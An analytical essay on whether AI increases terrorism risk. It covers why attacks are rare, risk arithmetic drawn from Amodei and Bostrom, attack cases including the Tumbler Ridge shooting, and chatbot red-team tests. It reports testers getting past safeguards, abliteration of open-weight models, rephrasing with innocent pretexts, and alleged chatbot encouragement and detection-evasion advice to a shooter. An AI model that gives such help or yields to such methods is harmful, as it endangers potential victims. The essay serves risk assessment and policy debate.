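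This explanation overlaps with the one that few people want to attack, but it implies that some people would attack if it were safe. If fear were the only obstacle, attacks that leave the attacker a good chance of escape should be much more common than suicidal ones. Some attackers have escaped. Nobody has identified the person who poisoned seven people in the Chicago area in 1982, for example. But murders of strangers by people who expect to get away with it are still rare, so fear can't be the only obstacle.

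The evidence on arrests is stronger. EU countries arrested 486 people for terrorist offences in 2025, at least 66 of them on suspicion of preparing an attack. Of the foiled plots in START's American data, 36% were foiled mainly through surveillance and another 29% mainly through informants.

Plotting alone doesn't necessarily keep a plot secret. Two thirds of the American plots involved only one person, but START classes just 14% as the work of true "lone wolves", who had no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with people they believed were fellow jihadists. Most of the other solo plotters had talked to somebody. About 63% of the definite or possible lone wolves (12 of 19) had at least some success, compared with about 13 of the 102 others.

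That is a huge difference, even allowing for lone plotters who gave up unnoticed. It fits a dilemma Kenney describes. Plotters have to practise and ask for help to become competent, but doing either exposes them to the police.

Critics argue that the number of foiled plots exaggerates the danger. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) reports that organisations studying terrorism prosecutions thought the US government had overstated its successes. In 12 of the plots in START's data, the authorities knew about the plan from the beginning and let it run to the last stage. In most of those cases, undercover officers supplied a fake bomb or other harmless weapons. Some of the people arrested might otherwise have lost interest or never found a real weapon. If the critics are right, the police prevented fewer attacks than the figures suggest, and the shortage of people willing and able to carry out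 attacks explains more of why they are rare.

### What each explanation predicts about AI

If attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out, better instructions will do little to make them more common. AI would increase the threat mainly by persuading more people to attack, and that increase might be large. If it persuaded one in every 1,000 people in Jenkins's pool, it would add 60 attackers to the 25 he counted, more than tripling the total, even if none of them were more skilled. Byman and Subrahmanian think a chatbot could act as a recruiter or confidant for an isolated person, but they stress that most isolated people never become terrorists and that exposure to propaganda rarely leads to violence by itself.

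If many attackers do not aim to kill, we should expect AI to lead to more propaganda, threats and fraud, with little change in deaths. The exception is the small number of people who want as many deaths as possible. Better tools would directly increase the harm they do.

If destruction is rare because attackers are incompetent, AI should increase both the number of successful attacks and their size. In START's data, 15 of the 22 plots that nobody interrupted over about 24 years succeeded completely. As a rough estimate, if AI had prevented every mistake in the other seven, complete successes would have risen by nearly half, though from a low base. The effect on deaths could be larger if people also attempted more difficult attacks. Byman and Subrahmanian expect only a modest improvement among low-level attackers, because AI can't remove stress and inexperience.

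If attackers prefer simple methods, AI would change what they do slowly at first. They would use it for tasks they already do, such as research and translation, and would mostly keep their old weapons. A new method could then spread quickly after one visible success, so several years without one would not be very reassuring.

Successful attacks could increase more if fewer plotters were caught than if plotters made fewer mistakes. If half of the 99 American plots in which somebody intervened had gone ahead, and had succeeded as often as the plots that nobody interrupted, there would have been about 34 more successful attacks, compared with seven from eliminating every mistake. The estimate of 34 is probably too high, since some of those plotters depended on undercover officers for their weapons. But police often find out about a plot because the plotter asked another person for advice. If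 a chatbot can replace that person, AI could make attackers harder to catch even when its advice is no better than a human's.

AI could also make would-be attackers easier to catch. In September 2025, two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives to attack a public figure, and Europol reports that their internet searches gave them away. Questions to a chatbot can leave similar evidence if the company keeps records and somebody checks them. But if a person runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company receives a record of their questions.

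## Could AI give the ability to kill on a large scale to the people who want to?

Most people who want to kill large numbers of strangers wouldn't know how to start an epidemic, and hardly anyone who knows how to work with dangerous viruses wants to start one. The main argument that AI could make lone actors far more dangerous, which predates chatbots, is that AI might give people who want to kill on a large scale the abilities of those experts.

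### From Joy to Amodei

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an article in the magazine Wired. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be different because "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". An engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can copy itself, so a single person could cause harm on an enormous scale. Joy thought it lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with bombs over 17 years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

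The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea more precise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. (Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.) Szilard could keep quiet, but other physicists would soon make the same discovery, and even if governments banned glass, there would still be pieces of it everywhere. Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

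Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the actors who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. They are one feature of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the world as it is now. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a terrible crime, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives.

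A "Type-1 vulnerability" exists if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under those conditions, the apocalyptic residual makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated only if at least 15% of the world's population dies (more than a billion people today) or the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade, so an attack that killed a million people would fall far short.

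A more damaging technology can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive in a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb with a year's work. If they could instead spend the year making a disease that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He considers it an open question whether any such technology is coming, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that none is.

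Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, applied the argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay from January 2026 that quotes Joy at length. Fortune (2026) noted that the worry wasn't new for Amodei, who had been warning about AI and biological weapons for years. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability.
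2. Today the two rarely occur in the same person.
3. AI could give the ability to almost anyone.
4. Among very many people, a few have the motive.
5. So, given enough time, one of them will probably succeed.

For the second step, Amodei suggests that motive and ability may even be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who might want to release one probably has none of these. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable AI would give the loner a virologist's ability by guiding him through each step over weeks or months and helping him correct his mistakes.

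### The arithmetic of rare malice

Suppose that 5 billion people use a very capable AI, and one in 100 million of them wants to kill on a huge scale. That makes 50 people. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, and their chances are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 61%. That leaves a 39% chance of at least one attack. In general, for N people who each have a yearly chance p,

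**chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

If each person's chance is 0.01% instead of 1%, the answer drops to about 0.5%. The last two rows of the table assume many more motivated people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or more than 5,000 of the 5 billion.

| People with the motive | Yearly chance that each succeeds | At least one attack in a year | At least one in ten years |
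|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 39% | 99% |

When the risk is small, it is roughly N, the number of AI users with the motive, times p, each person's chance of success. A hundredfold change in either has the same effect, but we know much less about p. A guess at the number of AI users is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten, and a guess at the share with the motive might be wrong by a factor of 100 or so. Nobody has measured p, which could be 1%, one in a million or practically zero. AI is also supposed to change p, so most of the disagreement is about that number.

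A modest increase in p would not produce the alarming rows. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Tripling p from 0.01% to 0.03% raises the yearly risk of an attack from 0.5% to 1.5%. That matters a great deal if the attack could kill millions, but reaching 39% would take a hundredfold increase in p. So Amodei's argument depends mainly on a forecast about future AI.

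John Sotos, a physician, used nearly the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long a civilisation would survive if many of its members could each end it. If 10,000 people could do so, and each had a one in 10 million chance of doing it in any year, the civilisation would have a 1% chance of ending within about ten years and a 50% chance within about 700.

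To estimate how many people might one day have the means, Sotos counted the people who had published scientific articles on genetic techniques. Over eight years there were about 1.5 million, of whom roughly 180,000 had written five or more. Most of them don't engineer organisms, so 180,000 is a high estimate of how many have the ability. If one in 100 million of them had the motive, the expected number with both would be 0.0018, so there would probably be nobody. Giving the same ability to 5 billion people would raise the expected number to 50, an increase of about 28,000 times. The increase would be this large even if motive and ability were unrelated, and larger if people who now have the ability were less likely than others to have the motive.

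The assumption of independence matters too. If all 50 people rely on the same AI and it makes the same mistake each time, they will all fail together. In the extreme case, where either everyone succeeds or nobody does, the chance of any attack in a year is 1% rather than 39%. The average number of attacks per year is the same, because a year with any attacks has 50 of them.

### How rare is the motive?

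*Existential Terrorism* (2023), by the terrorism researchers Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman, examines the motives of people who want to wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, an even rarer aim than killing a million people. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want this, because of delusions, despair or a private system of belief.

They are somewhat reassured that a lone individual would currently find it much harder than a group to cause such harm. Members of a group usually have to share a motive, and few ideologies could persuade several people to end the world. The candidates they discuss are beliefs that a better world will follow the destruction of this one, extreme environmentalism, and the philosophical view that ending all life would be justified because it would end all suffering. They conclude that terrorists are extremely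 unlikely to cause harm on this scale in the near to medium term.

AI might weaken that protection. A plotter who needs an expert has to find one who is willing to help, and a capable AI could take the expert's place. But it would not replace the people the plotter needs for physical work.

Airline pilots offer a rough check on how often people who could kill hundreds also want to. There are perhaps 300,000 pilots, and almost any of them could crash a plane. If the Germanwings, EgyptAir and China Eastern crashes were all deliberate, three pilots have done so in about 27 years, or one pilot in 2.7 million each year. At the same rate, 5 billion people would carry out nearly 2,000 such attacks a year. So 50 people with the motive doesn't look like an exaggeration, especially as airlines try to screen out dangerous pilots.

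However, a pilot who crashes a plane may mainly want to die, and killing 150 people is very different from killing millions. The pilot also needs only a few minutes and no special preparation. The comparison is most informative for a technology that is as easy to use as a plane is for a trained pilot.

Amodei's idea that able people are less likely to want to kill on a large scale is harder to check. He acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, but replies that if attacks are difficult, the people who succeed will be able ones, even if ability and motive are negatively correlated in the wider population. That is a fair point about successful attackers, but it explains less about ordinary recruits, although terrorist groups may also prefer educated ones. The correlation could even be positive among the most dangerous people. Sotos mentions that somebody might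 learn the necessary skills specifically to end civilisation.

### What "easy" leaves out

Bostrom assumes in his thought experiment that the bomb is easy to make. Making a real weapon takes materials, somewhere to work, practice and some luck, as well as instructions. Sotos counts only people with the "full stack", meaning those who can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it. By that test, he estimates that about two people could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are comparatively well known.

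Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough has not held up well so far. He wrote in 2000 that these new kinds of destruction were already widely within reach of individuals. Since then, knowledge of genetics has become far cheaper and easier to find, but nobody has carried out the kind of attack he feared. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of groups that wanted to end the world have always vastly exceeded their abilities. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, tried and failed to make biological weapons, even though it had money and a member trained in virology.

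Amodei agrees that information isn't enough. He compares the help he has in mind to technical support for somebody who can't fix a computer alone. His version is more plausible than Joy's because such help might make up for a lack of tacit knowledge. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes AI models as becoming more useful throughout the process of biological work, including solving problems in the laboratory. But in the 2026 laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than novices without it.

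Help with one step of an attack also achieves less when the attack requires several. Suppose an attack has five steps and a beginner has a 10% chance of getting through each, so the overall chance of success is one in 100,000. If AI makes one step certain and doesn't help with the others, the chance rises to one in 10,000. If it makes three steps certain, the chance rises to one in 100. So AI could help a lot with part of an attack and still leave the whole attack very unlikely to succeed, but the remaining difficulty could disappear quickly if AI improves at several steps at once.

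### Would they bother?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who want to kill may have no interest in the methods that AI makes possible. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. It could also take months of careful work, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

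Amodei adds that the kinds of murder people commit change for reasons that have little to do with technology. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, as killers copied one another. Killers may therefore ignore a new method for decades, which supports the objection, but a single notorious attack could also make the method popular.

The objection can greatly lower the estimated risk. Suppose a person who tries has a 1% chance of success, but only one in 100 of those with the motive tries in any given year. Then p is 0.01%, and the yearly risk from 50 people with the motive falls from 39% to 0.5%.

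Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". He argues that the motives of disturbed people can change at any time, that ideological terrorists may be much more patient, and that even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". He would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible. But he thinks that, over a few years and among millions of people, there is a serious risk of a major attack that could kill millions.

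His example of patience is the September 11 hijackers, who had an organisation to train them and keep them committed. Kaczynski is a better example for lone actors, since he kept making bombs for many years without help. Such people do exist, but we can't tell how long we would have to wait for an attack from the fact that it only has to happen once. The average wait is two or three years at a yearly risk of 39%, but 200 years at 0.5%, which would leave far more time to develop vaccines and other defences.

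Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, sums up the objection as "People Don't Do Things" in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to Amodei. He accepts that this is mostly true, arguing that the world would already look very different if it weren't. But because a few attacks cause most of the damage, he warns that the first competent attempt to succeed could be a catastrophe, possibly without smaller disasters first to warn us.

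Mowshowitz also points out that it helps to make misuse difficult and annoying. Somebody determined can get round any AI company's safeguards, but most would-be attackers won't make the effort. He doesn't expect this defence to work for ever.

It's less clear that making the motive rarer would reduce the risk. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5% or 10%, because a very destructive technology might need only one willing user. That is right for the third row of the table, where an attack is still almost certain if the number of people falls from 5,000 to 2,500. In the second row, halving the number would halve the risk, so preventing radicalisation is worth much more if mass killing remains difficult.

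### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is letting small groups do more and more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that many people believe this of guns, germs, hacking and other technologies, but he had not seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at a historical index of how deadly weapons are in theory. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as deadly per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

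This is good evidence against the idea that technology steadily makes individuals deadlier, but much weaker evidence about a sudden change. In Bostrom's imagined history, a graph of the damage done by individuals would have been flat until the first person used the glass and the battery.

Hanson also worries about basing policy on extreme cases. Bostrom's general remedy for a Type-1 vulnerability is for states to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack, and one of his examples is a society where everyone wears a camera and microphone around their neck. Giving a government that much power could itself lead to disaster. Hanson doubts that we can sensibly weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that call for less. His objection is especially strong here because a hundredfold change in one unmeasured number turns a remote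 danger into an urgent one, though that uncertainty doesn't make the lower number right.

### Small attacks, carefully aimed

Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorists and other dangerous organisations, thinks this debate focuses too much on enormous attacks. He agrees that AI companies should prepare for catastrophic weapons, but argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that AI may matter more by helping people attack chosen targets from a distance. Terrorists often limit their violence deliberately because they want a political result, and they may get it by killing a few particular people.

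Fishman compares this with programming, where AI has helped mediocre engineers become good ones and let people with no training build software. He thinks improving what the least skilled can do can be as revolutionary as improving what the most skilled can do. Attackers can also use cruder tools than an army, which needs to avoid hitting the wrong people. A terrorist who hates a whole category of people may not care about that, so a drone steered by a basic open-weight model might be good enough. Fishman expects attacks of this kind within the next few years. He discloses a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI developers.

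He assumes much less than Amodei does, because the attackers and the motives already exist and the weapons are much simpler. Being able to attack from miles away could also tempt people who now hold back for fear of death or prison.

However, the likely death toll is far smaller. If AI led to 20 extra attacks a year that killed two people each, 40 more people would die each year. A weapon that could kill a million people would cause the same number of expected deaths a year if somebody used it successfully once every 25,000 years on average. Even a very small chance of a catastrophe could therefore cause more expected deaths than the attacks Fishman describes.

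The number of deaths is a poor measure of a political attack's effect. In 2022 a man with a homemade gun killed Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister of Japan, because he believed Abe had supported the Unification Church, which he blamed for ruining his family. Abe was the only person killed, but in 2025 a Japanese court ordered the church's dissolution.

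## What have violent individuals got from AI so far?

Since the start of 2025, several people have asked a chatbot for help before attacking someone or trying to. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova collected cases from Europe and North America in *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), a study from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague. They left out people who used AI only to make propaganda, because they were studying whether AI helps people prepare attacks. The study counts at least eleven plots in one passage and twelve in another. One of the most recent suspects is a teenager in Montreal, whom police arrested in August 2026 over an alleged plan to attack a school.

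A dozen plots involving AI in nearly two years is not many for two continents, when Europol counted 45 terrorist attacks in the EU alone in 2025. The true number is probably higher, since investigators don't always get hold of a suspect's chats and may not publish them before a trial. But people now use chatbots for homework, recipes and tax returns, so some attackers would use them even if they made no difference to the plot.

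Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, keeps a broader list that includes mass violence without a terrorist motive. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" and links them to more than 70 deaths. The total includes deaths whether the chatbot supplied something essential or repeated what the attacker already knew, so the only way to find out how much the chatbot helped is to look at individual attacks.

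### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Delhi

Four attacks come up repeatedly in the debate. The evidence that AI played a part comes from a different kind of source for each.

| Attack | People killed, excluding the attacker | Source of the evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cybertruck explosion, Las Vegas, January 2025 | 0 | Police, from the attacker's ChatGPT questions |
| Fertility clinic bombing, Palm Springs, US, May 2025 | 0 | FBI, in a criminal case against an alleged supplier |
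| Car bombing near the Red Fort, Delhi, November 2025 | More than 10 | Indian investigators' charge sheet |
| School shooting, Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | 8 | Chat logs quoted in lawsuits against OpenAI |

A charge sheet and a lawsuit contain accusations. They may turn out to be right, but they are not findings of a court.

The Las Vegas attacker was a serving US Special Forces soldier. He shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel, and the fireworks and fuel he had loaded into it exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Brobst notes in Breaking Defense that law enforcement described this as the first known case of somebody using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public, along with warnings against illegal activity.

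A search engine would have answered the same sort of question, and the man also had a long military career behind him. Without ChatGPT, he might have spent another evening on research, but it is hard to see how the outcome would have been different.

In Palm Springs, a 25-year-old man blew up his car outside a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring four people. The FBI found that he had asked an AI chat program about making explosions. It also alleged that another man had sent him a large quantity of explosive material and stayed at his house, where they experimented in the garage. The second man died in custody before trial.

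If the FBI is right, the Palm Springs bomber had materials, practice and a knowledgeable friend, which most would-be bombers lack. The chatbot may have saved him time, but it would have been much easier to replace than his friend, since written instructions for bombs were available long before chatbots, as the Oklahoma City attack showed.

The Delhi bombing was the work of a cell rather than a lone actor. Indian investigators filed their charge sheet in May 2026. According to the CSIS brief by Byman and Subrahmanian, the charge sheet reportedly says that the main accused, whom it links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a "rocket". *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) also reports that the cell researched bomb-making with ChatGPT.

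The word "rocket" is unclear, because the attackers used a car. Byman and Subrahmanian take it to mean an improvised bomb. If it meant an actual rocket, ChatGPT was helping with a weapon that wasn't used in the attack. Either way, the accused also had YouTube for the same purpose, and the police had seized nearly three tonnes of explosive material from the wider network only days before. ChatGPT may have improved the mixture, but it couldn't have supplied the material, and nothing made public so far shows that the bomb would have failed without ChatGPT's help.

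### Tumbler Ridge

The case that AI made a difference is strongest for the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) sets out what the Canadian authorities have said. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She also shot dead five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and wounded more than two dozen other people.

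OpenAI flagged the shooter's account and shut it down for discussions of gun violence eight months before the attack, but didn't tell the police, according to *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. She signed in with another account and carried on. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting law enforcement, and the company said it had improved how it assesses threats and detects people who come back after a ban.

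Most of the other details come from an amended complaint that the plaintiffs filed on 8 December 2026. They include survivors, relatives of the victims and the province of British Columbia. They allege that ChatGPT:

- went along with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, and wrote an imaginary news story and an encyclopaedia entry based on her wish to kill
- gave her advice on firearms, and helped her fix a fault in a 3D-printed part that she is thought to have used in the attack
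- told her that she would be "infamous" and "worshipped" if she killed enough people
- advised her on avoiding detection after she explained why she had lost her first account
- discussed the timing of school shootings with her on the day of the attack.

According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the complaint also accuses OpenAI's management of overruling its own staff by rejecting two recommendations to refer the account to the police. OpenAI says its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. The plaintiffs argue that the company kept quiet to protect its valuation and avoid liability. This claim about motive is much harder to prove than the existence of the recommendations.

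OpenAI has been trying to get the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits dismissed since September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In its latest arguments, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company denies having the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively, and says ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of the shooter's requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

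Both sides could be right about the logs. A chatbot can refuse 1,800 requests and still answer hundreds of others, and those answers matter more than the refusals if they contain what the person needed. The 1,800 refusals are also awkward for OpenAI, because few innocent users can have been refused that often.

A search engine would have done as well for general information about guns and past school shootings, which is easy to find. It is less useful for fixing a faulty part, because a person can tell a chatbot what went wrong and get an answer that fits. Kenney thought online manuals could not provide this sort of practical coaching. A hobbyists' forum could have, but the shooter would have had to ask strangers. If the repair allowed her to fire more shots, it may have led to more deaths, but nobody has shown that it did.

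Of what the attacker got from ChatGPT, encouragement would have been the hardest to get from a search engine. But people can also provide encouragement. Prosecutors in the United States have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy in the attack, alleging that she chatted with the attacker for months, gave her advice and agreed to livestream the shooting. If that is true, the attacker would have had an accomplice to encourage her even without ChatGPT. The chatbot may still have had an effect, because encouragement from both may have influenced her more than encouragement from the accomplice alone.

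A chatbot encouraged a would-be attacker before ChatGPT was released. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had told a chatbot "girlfriend" named Sarai that he planned to kill the Queen, and it had responded approvingly. It taught him nothing about weapons, so it would have passed a safety assessment that looked only for technical help.

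A phone call from OpenAI to the police might have been the easiest way to change the outcome at Tumbler Ridge. Eight months before the attack, OpenAI had a record of what the attacker was writing, and she had identified herself in her chats as a teenager in that town. Nobody can know whether the police would have acted on a report, or acted in time, but OpenAI had a chance to alert them that nobody would have had if she had written only in a private notebook.

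### An armed group gets more out of the same chatbot

The most detailed evidence of attackers using AI comes from Nigeria, and it concerns an organisation rather than individuals. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed former members of Boko Haram and of its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 people, according to Dexter Ingram's *The handler was the app* (2026). In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich describes AI as part of Boko Haram's combat and day-to-day operations. Renard and his co-authors at ICCT add that, according to her study, the fighters used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful, and that jihadist groups train their regional affiliates in AI.

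One episode shows why a group can get more from a chatbot than an individual can. Fighters from the Islamic State faction wanted to cross the trenches around a military base, so they asked an AI how to copy the motorcycle jumps in a film. It gave them steps. Mechanics then tuned the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* (2026), 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Ingram adds that they then took the base.

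The instructions were not nearly enough. About two thirds of the men who tried to follow them died, and the group succeeded because it had mechanics, time, a place to practise and more riders. It acquired the tacit knowledge in the usual way, through repeated failed attempts, until some of its members could do it well. A lone actor who fails the first time may not be able to try again.

Former fighters are telling these stories from memory, and some may exaggerate. They also cannot know how their attacks would have gone without AI. Still, the use they describe is hard to dismiss as idle curiosity. Juelich found that the use of AI had remained conventional, though some former members told her the group had previously considered weapons that could cause mass casualties.

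### Testing the chatbots

Researchers can also pose as attackers. The best-known attempt is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO staff secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, giving each a single scenario. Two produced plans for a bombing with mass casualties. The other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid to cause economic damage, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce.

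The safeguards on all four responded by refusing requests, deleting information or suspending the account, but GAO's staff got past them with well-known techniques. The staff then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO sent one of the companies more than 300 prompts. The company said that about a third got harmless answers, another third got refusals, and the rest got replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO pointed out that his team had still got what it wanted. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the test.

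GAO acknowledges that none of the information was new. It sees the chatbots' advantage as assembling the information into a plan in hours instead of weeks or months. That may well be true, but none of the four tests gave the same task to someone with only a search engine. Adding four such testers for 12 hours each would have made the experiment much better. The testers also knew how to get around safeguards, which not every potential attacker does, and they never had to buy, build or carry anything.

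Tech Against Terrorism's test was much broader but much shallower. Its researchers put almost 2,500 requests, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 models. They made each request once, in English, with no follow-up. Around a third of the responses gave "usable uplift" beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the material.

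Two of the 27 were open-weight models whose safeguards somebody had removed, a process called abliteration. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which raises the average, but not by much. The German broadcaster DW reports that 32% of all answers were usable. If each model got the same number of questions, and every answer from the two altered models was usable, the other 25 would have given usable answers about 27% of the time.

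The results varied widely with the subject and wording of the request. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting guns. Giving an innocent reason for a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was identical. Claude and Falcon3 did best, and whether a model was open or closed did not explain how well it did.

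A follow-up in October led to a more alarming headline. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 60% of more than 130 AI systems failed. However, according to *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026), the systems failed after abliteration, which removes a model's safeguards. In the article's example, the score of one of Meta's small Llama models fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3. If that account is right, the 60% mostly measures how easily people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and is a poor guide to what an ordinary person gets from an ordinary chatbot.

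### Why a helpful answer need not be uplift

When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested chatbots, ChatGPT offered maps of a campus to a user who had asked about school violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* (2026) mentions this among the troubling responses in the study, in which chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time. ChatGPT shouldn't have offered the maps, but schools and universities publish them for visitors, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing.

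Tech Against Terrorism's graders tried to allow for this. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, likewise measures uplift against ordinary public sources. An answer also counts if it is quicker or more reliable than those sources, but "confident nonsense" does not count. This definition is sensible and much stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal. But the graders still had to estimate how much an answer added to those sources by reading it, without watching anyone try to use it.

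An invented example shows how the share of people who get a usable answer from a chatbot can overstate its effect on attacks. Suppose 100 people who want to kill ask a chatbot for help, and 33 get a usable answer. Of those, 25 could have found the same thing in an evening with a search engine. Of the other eight, six never get the materials or lose their nerve. The chatbot has then enabled two of the 100 people, or 2%, to carry out an attack they couldn't have managed otherwise.

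Two extra attackers in every hundred could still be a lot, depending on what they do. Saving the other 25 an evening also matters. Someone who is furious on Friday may have calmed down by the time a three-week plan is ready, but not if the plan takes 12 hours. Speed could therefore increase the number of attempts even when the chatbot supplies nothing new. None of these tests could detect that effect, because the testers had no desire to attack anyone that could fade while they planned.

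Refusals can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a chatbot seem safer than it is. If a chatbot turned down 80% of requests about explosives, and each refusal were independent of the last, a person who made five requests would get at least one answer about two times in three. Real refusals are not independent, and companies can suspend somebody who keeps asking. Still, GAO's 300 prompts and the 1,800 refusals in the Tumbler Ridge case both involved a user who kept going, which a test with single questions leaves out.

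### Modest gains or a growing danger?

Sceptics think this record shows terrorists doing the same things slightly faster. AI lets them search for targets, translate documents and write propaganda with less effort, but they could already do all of that. A chatbot can also invent facts, and prosecutors can show its records to a jury. Sceptics also argue that preparing for imagined AI attacks takes money and attention away from ordinary counter-terrorism.

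Byman and Subrahmanian largely agree. In their CSIS brief, they approvingly quote the judgement that many warnings about AI and terrorism rest on imagined worst cases, with little evidence of actual use. They expect AI to bring incremental improvements in planning, because it mostly organises existing information and adapts it to the user. They forecast only modest gains for low-level attackers, but add that small improvements matter where lone actors are already a serious risk or a capable group is already carrying out many attacks.

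*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official security reports from 23 EU countries and also found a threat that was "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed." Most of those reports came out in 2025, so they provide little evidence about the models of 2026.

Brobst is more worried, and argues in Breaking Defense that AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and neglected guns and ordinary bombs, which already kill thousands of people a year. He wants the companies to hire specialists in conventional weapons, tighten safeguards on them, and work with the police to find suspicious accounts. He responds to the objection that the information is already public by saying that people are more likely to use information when it is easy to get.

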